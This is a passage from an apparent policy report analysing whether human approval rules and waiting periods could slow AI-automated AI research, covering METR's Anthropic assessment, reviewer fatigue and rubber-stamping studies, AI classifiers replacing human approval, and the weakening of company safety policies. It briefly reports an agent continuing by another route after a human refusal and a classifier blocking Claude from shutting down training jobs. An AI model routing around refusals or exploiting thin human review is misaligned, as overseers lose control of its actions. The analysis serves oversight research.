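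By a rough calculation from Gan's figures, a complete two-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to about 69%, and a four-month pause would lower it to about 63%. A pause of about eight months would lower it to 51%, the same as customer-funded safety research. A waiting period that delayed AI by the same number of months would probably reduce the risk less in this model, because much of its delay comes later, when each extra month with a highly capable AI carries more risk.

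Another of Gan's results supports this conclusion. At the allocation Gan examines most closely, moving a little computing power to safety research removes 25% more risk if it comes from capabilities research than if it comes from serving customers. The delay to capabilities research accounts for that difference, which is a fifth of the total benefit, and the safety research itself accounts for the rest.

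The conclusion about where to take computing power from is less secure. Gan assumes that when the 18 months end, the computing power that capabilities research no longer needs can go straight to customers. Slowing research then hurts customers a lot, because it delays that transfer. Taking computing power from capabilities research would do less harm than taking it from customers if customers could not use the extra computing power, or if capabilities research started with more than about 64% of the company's total. Gan notes that by Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, a regulator should take computing power from capabilities research too. A regulator willing to let customers lose much more than 11.5% should also do so, since each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

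Gan's model also provides a partial check on Larsen and Dean's estimate. In the model, cutting the share of computing power for capabilities research from 50% to 25% delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months. By the same formula, a cut to 15% would delay it by a little over seven months. The comparison is loose because Larsen and Dean start from a higher research share and count from January 2027, not from the Automated Coder milestone. But it suggests that a year is near the optimistic end for a cap of this size.

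Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% from Lifland and colleagues' August proposals, which used them only as examples, so the risk figures are not new evidence. In those proposals, the 40% described a system of continuing risk assessments that kept the United States ahead of China. Gan treated it as the result of a 12-month pause, which makes safety research look productive and so favours any policy that leads to more of it. Gan also assumes that a regulator can enforce the split and that no rival company reacts to it.

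Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when extra time is most useful. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research produces as much knowledge at the beginning as at the end, so early work is worth more because it protects against everything that comes later. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect late months to be much more productive, because far more capable AIs would be doing the research. That would strengthen the case for a waiting period, which slows the late stages most. But people would have to trust those AIs with safety research when they have the most reason to worry about them.

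## Company records: how much of the loop still passes through people

Until 2026, forecasters mostly had to guess how much of a leading company's research was already being done by AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since released figures on how much of their code AI writes, and METR has measured how quickly Anthropic's models are improving.

### Who writes the code

Anthropic traced the code that reached production in May 2026 and found that Claude had written more than 80% of the lines. The company considers this figure conservative, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

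The eightfold rise in code per engineer is also a count of lines, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, which roughly fits the assumption about quality. It is harder to tell whether Claude uses more lines to do the same job.

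凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) gives figures for Google DeepMind up to September 2026, which it credits to a DeepMind safety report. AI did most of the writing in 91.3% of code changes. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add code to the shared codebase) were "fully autonomous", meaning that a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. 凤凰网 concludes that the other 88.1% still needed people to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite core parts by hand. That goes too far, since the 88.1% includes any merge request where a person gave three short instructions, which might take a minute. The definition also leaves out review time, so a person could have spent an hour checking a "fully autonomous" change before it merged.

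The two companies' figures can be used to estimate how many changes an approval rule would cover, but not how much delay it would cause to approve each one. A rule for all AI-written changes would apply to most new code at both companies. If the rule exempted changes that a person had guided through at least three rounds of instructions, it would cover only about an eighth of DeepMind's merges.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

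Counting code is a weak measure of how fast the models improve. The most detailed attempt to measure that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic invited the assessment and gave METR free use of its models, but METR took no payment.

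The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

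Outsiders could not easily have seen this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. A regulator who watched only public releases would therefore have noticed the acceleration late.

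METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and thinks factors other than AI helped start it in late 2025. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the missing parts (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The public can examine the trend in scores but cannot check METR's basis for the 80% estimate.

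There are some grounds for that trust. METR criticised the redactions openly, although it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by doing so. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find much acceleration.

Anthropic's public statement was less informative than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section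 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An approval requirement that starts at a measured speed would invite the same dispute over small differences, and companies would have a stronger incentive to argue for the lower figure.

### AI or computing power

METR ruled out growth in training compute, which is the computing power that produces the final models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out research compute, which researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli relies on an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

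software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They have K times as many ideas ready to test, so extra compute becomes more valuable to the company. If the price of compute stays the same, the company does best to expand its research compute K-fold too. Progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, with AI supplying 55% of the gain and compute 45%. If METR's 80% covers both, AI's share of the acceleration is 44% and compute's is 36%.

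The price of research compute probably rises as a company uses more, because the company must buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI would earn 80% of the credit it shares with computing power only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. AI would then still account for 64% of the whole acceleration (80% of METR's 80%).

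Tadepalli's argument rests on what a sensible company would do, not on a record of what Anthropic did. Some remarks by Anthropic staff support it. One researcher quoted in Barlark's summary reports being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and another describes trying ten ideas at once to see which work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have provided better evidence. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the split.

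The split between AI and other causes matters because an approval requirement for models can remove only the part of the acceleration that AI causes. If progress now runs at twice its earlier pace, and AI's share is a share of the extra speed, subtracting that part from the current pace gives the pace that would remain.

| Estimate | AI's share of the acceleration | Pace without it (earlier pace = 1) |
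|---|---|---|
| METR | 80% | 1.2 |
| Tadepalli, if extra computing power gets steeply more expensive | 64% | 1.4 |
| Tadepalli, at a constant price | 44% | 1.6 |

No proposed gate would slow Anthropic this much at once. During a 14-day wait, Anthropic would lose only the newest model's advantage over the previous one. A capability freeze at today's level would leave the present acceleration in place and prevent only what stronger models might add. Tadepalli's argument favours a cap on research compute, which would directly limit an input that a gate on models leaves alone.

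METR and Tadepalli may be answering slightly different questions. Tadepalli suggests that METR credited AI with the effect of the extra computing power because that power became useful only once AI had arrived. If so, both could be right about the effect of a gate, but over different periods. If Anthropic could no longer use AI for research, it would still have the extra chips and could run more experiments than it could without them, so Tadepalli's smaller estimate of AI's share would be the better guide at first. With fewer ideas to test, the company might later move some chips to other work, and the loss would then approach METR's larger estimate.

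### How much faster each researcher works

The dispute also affects estimates of how much a company would lose by giving up its best AI. Cotra starts from the doubling in the pace of progress. Software is only one source of more capable models, alongside training compute, so it must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour has sped up, the labour gain must be the square of the software gain, which means researchers have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises the present figure to about 10 because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

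These figures would fall a lot if Tadepalli is right. If Anthropic had expanded research compute in step with its researchers' productivity, the first estimate would be 2 to 3 instead of 4 to 9. That is closer to Kwa's result and to a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about 4 compared with having no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure at that time was somewhat lower.

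A claim that AI makes employees 4x more productive can mean very different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its employees had no AI but could somehow do four hours of work in every hour, on everything from meetings to coding. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

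Directly comparing people with and without AI has also become difficult. METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the software developers in its trials held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trials therefore missed some of the work where AI helps most, and probably underestimated its benefit.

### Where people still hold work up

Anthropic has named human code review as a new bottleneck, but its account does not give the number of changes waiting, how long they wait or how much time a reviewer spends on each. METR studied bottlenecks in more depth, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the conclusion that was left unredacted, which is that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. If so, the review queue probably causes delays that Anthropic can manage and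 does not yet limit its overall pace.

The need for people to choose what to work on also limits the research. Anthropic reports having far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. To see whether Claude could take over some of these choices, the company examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

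Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 that found a larger gap. AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment but did badly at using feedback and at abandoning an approach that had plainly failed. METR's similar but more cautious finding from inside Anthropic was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

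An approval rule would therefore delay some steps much more than others. Where people already choose the direction, as with the main decisions about a training run, requiring their formal approval might add little delay. The delay would be greatest for routine code and experiments, which AI now produces in large numbers with few instructions. These are also the changes a company could most easily argue are too minor to need approval.

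The effect of a waiting period depends just as much on the time between training a model and using it for research, which Anthropic's account does not include. The company's charts mark internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release, and staff were already rating the model in the March poll. Field and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other preparation before releasing GPT-4, but that delay applied to the public. A 14-day wait would add only four days if Anthropic would normally spend ten days testing a new model before its researchers could use it, but the full 14 if researchers would normally get the model on the first day.

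### What researchers expected

Of the 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected people's part in the work to shrink in similar stages. AI first speeds up individual researchers, while human oversight still limits the pace. Next, it handles parts of projects on its own while people set the direction. In the last stage, it runs whole research cycles. The figures from Anthropic and DeepMind put both companies at about the second stage in 2026.

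The interviews ended in September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured, so hindsight did not shape the answers. But only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues found some of them through papers on self-improvement and others through earlier interviewees' recommendations, which probably favoured people who take the idea seriously. Even within this group, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

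Twenty of the interviewees gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that a released model would also speed up competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned scarce computing power, since companies cannot use the same chips for customers and research at once. One of them guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. A startup founder expected companies to release their models, because "holding a model back is expensive" and companies must show investors growing revenue.

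Brinton and Patel propose that a model must be public before it can do research. If the half who expected secrecy are right, this rule would burden companies more than a simple wait of the same length. Any rule on internal use would also need inspectors inside the company.

### Running under a stricter gate

All of these records come from companies that set their own approval rules and can relax them when work piles up. The records cannot show how long review would take if the reviewer had to understand each change, or how much research a company would move to areas that needed no approval. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down, but it does not predict by how much.

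Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide the first direct evidence. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and to have them monitor measures such as how much of the research AI does and how computing power is used. The evaluators could record how much work researchers complete with the older model during each wait and with the new one afterwards.

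Researchers who know that a better model will be available in two weeks might save their hardest tasks for it, much as METR's developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Output would then fall during the wait and rise sharply afterward, so measuring only the fall would exaggerate the research lost. The dates when successive models finish training would be a better measure, but separating the effect of the wait from other changes between models would take several generations.

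## Experiments on human and AI reviewers

Requiring approval for each change slows development only while people spend real time on each decision. Recent experiments and field studies show whether people keep spending that time when AI gets better or produces more. Most of these studies cover ordinary professionals and software developers, who face less pressure to move fast than staff at a leading AI company.

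### People working with stronger models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Yale University in which more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts did typical tasks from their own professions. The tasks took about 26 minutes each on average. Participants were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 fee.

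Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, but quality did not improve in the same way. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people without AI received an average grade of 3.52, and people with AI about 4.35, however strong their model was. Merali also had experts grade answers the models produced alone. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People therefore improved the answers of the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but made those of the strongest models worse.

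Participants in the trial did the tasks themselves with help from a chatbot, so it did not test the review an approval rule would require, in which a person receives finished work and accepts or rejects it. Someone who handed in the best model's answer unchanged would have scored above 6 and earned the bonus. On these tasks, the least human effort would have given the best result, and a company that noticed this would have good reason to take people out of the process.

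The figures on time look better for an approval requirement as a brake. If the human work on each item shrinks by only 8% a year, it takes more than eight years to halve. But these figures apply to people who have to produce something. Approving takes much less time, and nothing in the work itself forces an approver to slow down.

### Approval under heavy load

Many developers now use a simple form of per-change approval when they work with coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asked its user before running a command or modifying a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate alone does not show that users are careless, since most commands are routine and safe.

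To measure how closely people check approval requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

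The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they were probably less careful than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the rejection rate may have fallen partly because people who approve requests quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth one. The company was about to replace these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, a rejection rate of 17% at the start of a session is very low, and fatigue cannot explain much of that.

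Many developers remove the approval step. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of those rules allow practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, automatic approval let the action through. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm.

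In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), developers said they gave up reading the details because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study warns that a long run of approvals may reflect a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. Refusing takes more of the reviewer's time than approving when the agent responds with a new request.

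People also tend to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, which psychologists call automation bias. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. A reviewer who is confident that code is secure has little reason to check it further.

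Permission requests take seconds to answer, whereas an approval requirement for AI research would probably look more like code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code on GitHub, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of a person's reviews.

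These reviewers approved far less often than people answering permission requests, and most of their other reviews left comments without a verdict. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1% between January and June 2025, so general leniency does not explain the increase in approvals of agents' code. The proposed changes did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents' code improved during those months, approving more of it with fewer comments was partly sensible.

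Reviewers commented less, but the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that the changes spent longer in the queue and that people spent less time reading them. A ten-hour wait slows AI development as much as ten hours of reading, but it is easier to eliminate. A company can assign more reviewers or accept quicker reviews without changing the approval rule.

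A queue also cannot grow forever. *The Final Bottleneck*, a programmer's essay, describes an open-source project with more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting, some of which would be too out of date to merge by the time anyone read them. The essay offers two solutions. One is to limit what comes in, as the maintainers of the project Pi do by automatically closing proposals from people they do not trust. A company that complied with a requirement for human approval of each change would likewise have to limit its own AI systems' output to what people could review. The other is to have machines review their own work while people "rubber stamp in the morning".

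### Handing the approval to AI

Anthropic chose the second option for permission requests. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have run in auto mode, where an AI classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode is also the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. In one internal case, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

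In the experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It caught 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it missed. Keeping the testers as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company with similar results would struggle to justify human approval as a way of catching errors.

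Removing the step also saves time. Anthropic's business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes than those who don't. If fewer interruptions explain the whole difference, permission requests took up a fifth of the time spent on each change. The true share may be lower, since teams that adopt auto mode early may be more productive anyway.

An approval rule can remain formally in force under this kind of delegation. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 changes a day, carefully reviewing one takes 15 minutes, and approving one with a click takes 10 seconds.

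| What people do | Hours of human work for 1,000 changes a day | Hours for 10,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review every change carefully | 250 | 2,500 |
| Click to approve every change | 2.8 | 28 |
| Carefully review the 10% that an AI picks out | 25 | 250 |
| Sign an AI's daily report | Less than 0.02 | Less than 0.02 |

If someone also signs for the changes that the AI cleared, the company can describe every row as human approval, and its records will show a person's name beside each change. But the careful reviews would occupy more than 30 full-time staff, while a signature takes a minute at most. Once the time people spend reviewing stops rising with the number of changes, review no longer limits the loop to human speed.

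To find out whether the approval requirement still slowed anything, an inspector would have to measure how long people spent on each decision. Companies could easily inflate that record by leaving a change open on a reviewer's screen. A 60-day waiting period avoids this problem because it lasts just as long whether people or AIs do the checking.

### Can AI judge research?

Deciding which research should go ahead takes more judgement than recognising a command that would delete a production database, and AI reviewers do much worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

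To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. The 77% comes from checking those choices against the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

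The human figure therefore describes cases where the better proposal was fairly clear. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, researchers agreed only 53% of the time on proposals that answered the same question. An approval decision based on one person's first impression of a research proposal would be close to random. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgments were counted, and the process took about ten minutes of each researcher's time per proposal.

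A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought this was too little time for a considered opinion, and objected that the model had also worked with very little text and no web search. Fable 5 did better with more effort, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

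Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and small differences between models mean little.

AI does far better at research judgement when it can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models chose the experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while a separate coding agent did the programming so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since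 December 2025.

Success in TasteVal means that an experiment raises a score, while the only standard in TASTE is what other researchers think. Much capabilities research resembles the work in TasteVal, because a company can measure whether a new training method makes a model better. Safety research more often resembles the work in TASTE. A company that hands decisions to AI wherever it performs well would therefore remove people from capabilities research first and keep them longest in safety research, which is the opposite of what a brake on capabilities requires.

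This would not follow if reviewers judged only whether a change was safe. An AI that picks excellent experiments may still be a poor judge of their dangers, so a company could keep human reviewers just to assess safety. It would then have to accept that these reviewers, who are its slowest, would delay its fastest research.

### Screening changes for people

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they could leave people with fewer decisions and more time for each. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for requests whose effects are hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their businesses run on.

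Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. A plan sets the direction for a lot of later work and is easier to form an opinion about than a single command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites usage data showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking every step so that they could watch for the important ones. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

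Screening looks clearly better at catching errors than asking people to approve everything, but it removes most of the delay that would slow development. The saving in human time runs out, though, as the AI produces more changes. At 10,000 changes a day, the 10% that reach people again take 250 hours to review, which was the reviewers' workload before screening. The company can then hire more reviewers, slow the AI down or tell the screening AI to refer fewer changes. The last option is the cheapest and can be done by changing one setting.

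Screening also depends on the AI knowing which changes matter. In Anthropic's experiment, the danger of each command was visible in a single line. A small change to training data might look harmless and still shape the next model's goals, and the results from TASTE give little reason to trust current models to judge this. When Claude Code's classifier blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user, which means many blocked actions don't take up a person's time either.

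A legislature could preserve some of the delay by listing the decisions that people must make, such as starting a large training run or choosing its data, and setting a minimum time for each. AI could screen everything else. People would face a handful of decisions a month, few enough to avoid the fatigue that Anthropic's testers showed, and the rest of the loop would have to wait for those decisions no matter how many smaller changes the AI had cleared. But most of the guaranteed delay would come from the minimum time, as it does under a waiting period, and review would add to it only when reviewers chose to take longer.

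## What happened to earlier approval rules when they held work up

The more an approval rule slows a company down, the more the company gains by loosening it. AI companies have published their own rules on dangerous capabilities since 2023, and US agencies have required approval for drugs, aircraft and reactors for much longer. In each case, the rules eventually delayed something people badly wanted.

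### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the scaling of its models whenever their capabilities outran its safety measures. It added in a footnote that competition was no excuse, because another company having a dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

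That version had no threshold for automated AI research. Its closest threshold was for a model showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company later decided that this ability did not need stronger safeguards at the level first chosen. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the threshold to one that only prompts more testing. It also added a threshold for AI research, which it has since revised several times.

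| Version | Threshold for automated AI research | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None | Pause scaling if safety measures fell behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically speeds up progress | Secure the model against non-state thieves at minimum, and make a case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals |
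| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | For dramatic acceleration, secure the model against state-level thieves at minimum |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress into one | Carry out its own safety plans, and delay development only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or doubles the pace of progress in a way likely to cause further acceleration | As in 3.0 |

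Some smaller changes came just after a rule caused difficulty, or just before it could. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its rules extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. In May 2025, the company excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what its stronger security level had to prevent, reasoning that the dangers at that level mostly did not involve employees stealing a model. It activated that level for the first time the same month.

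Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still required the company to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed the stronger security, and to wait until that security was in place. But another footnote now let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

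On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and ended the general promise to pause.

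Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, and in biology, laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

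Competition, dismissed as an excuse in the 2023 footnote, was now a main argument for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay development if it is clearly in the lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company believes it no longer has a significant lead, which is when it would start to lose its position by delaying.

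Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone. He also noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A commenter on its LessWrong copy replied that the old policy had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have included the condition from the start. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, preferred an open retreat to a quiet change just before a release, but concluded that Anthropic had given up hard barriers to releasing models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

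Later versions narrowed the definition further. Readers could have taken version 3.0 to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling in the overall pace of progress, which is much harder to reach. In the staff poll a month earlier, the median respondent had already estimated a fourfold gain in output. In July, the company excluded cases where progress would be dramatically slower without AI but its overall pace is steady or falling. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had been hard to define.

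Anthropic also tightened some rules. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose when it redacts a public report. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed an automated search for ways around its filters almost three months early. The search was one of the safety projects linked to the research threshold. These changes give outsiders more information and improve the safeguards, but none makes the company wait.

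### What Anthropic did at the threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's decision that it had met the threshold through three versions of a filing for investors. In the first, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

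Cotra had argued four days earlier that METR's evidence already put Anthropic past the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If Anthropic did cross it in July, the formal decision came almost four months late, a delay about twice as long as the wait Amodei proposes for each new model.

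Under the 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration would have required at least security against state-level thieves. Under the 2026 policy, it required Anthropic to pursue its own plans for security, monitoring and testing, and to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but not to stop research. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic restricted itself more than its policy required. It adopted the 14-day wait (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026) and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A company that loosens its written rules can therefore still become more cautious in practice. But Anthropic can withdraw both measures whenever it likes, and the pause on releases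 reduces its revenue without directly slowing its research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded several kinds of risk from low to critical. The company would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing one whose risk was still critical. Models that could carry out AI research entirely on their own were among those rated critical.

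OpenAI first revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, making AI self-improvement a separate category. A model now reaches the High threshold if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. The framework requires stronger security at High and, at Critical, safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI also promised to halt development at Critical until it had specified those safeguards.

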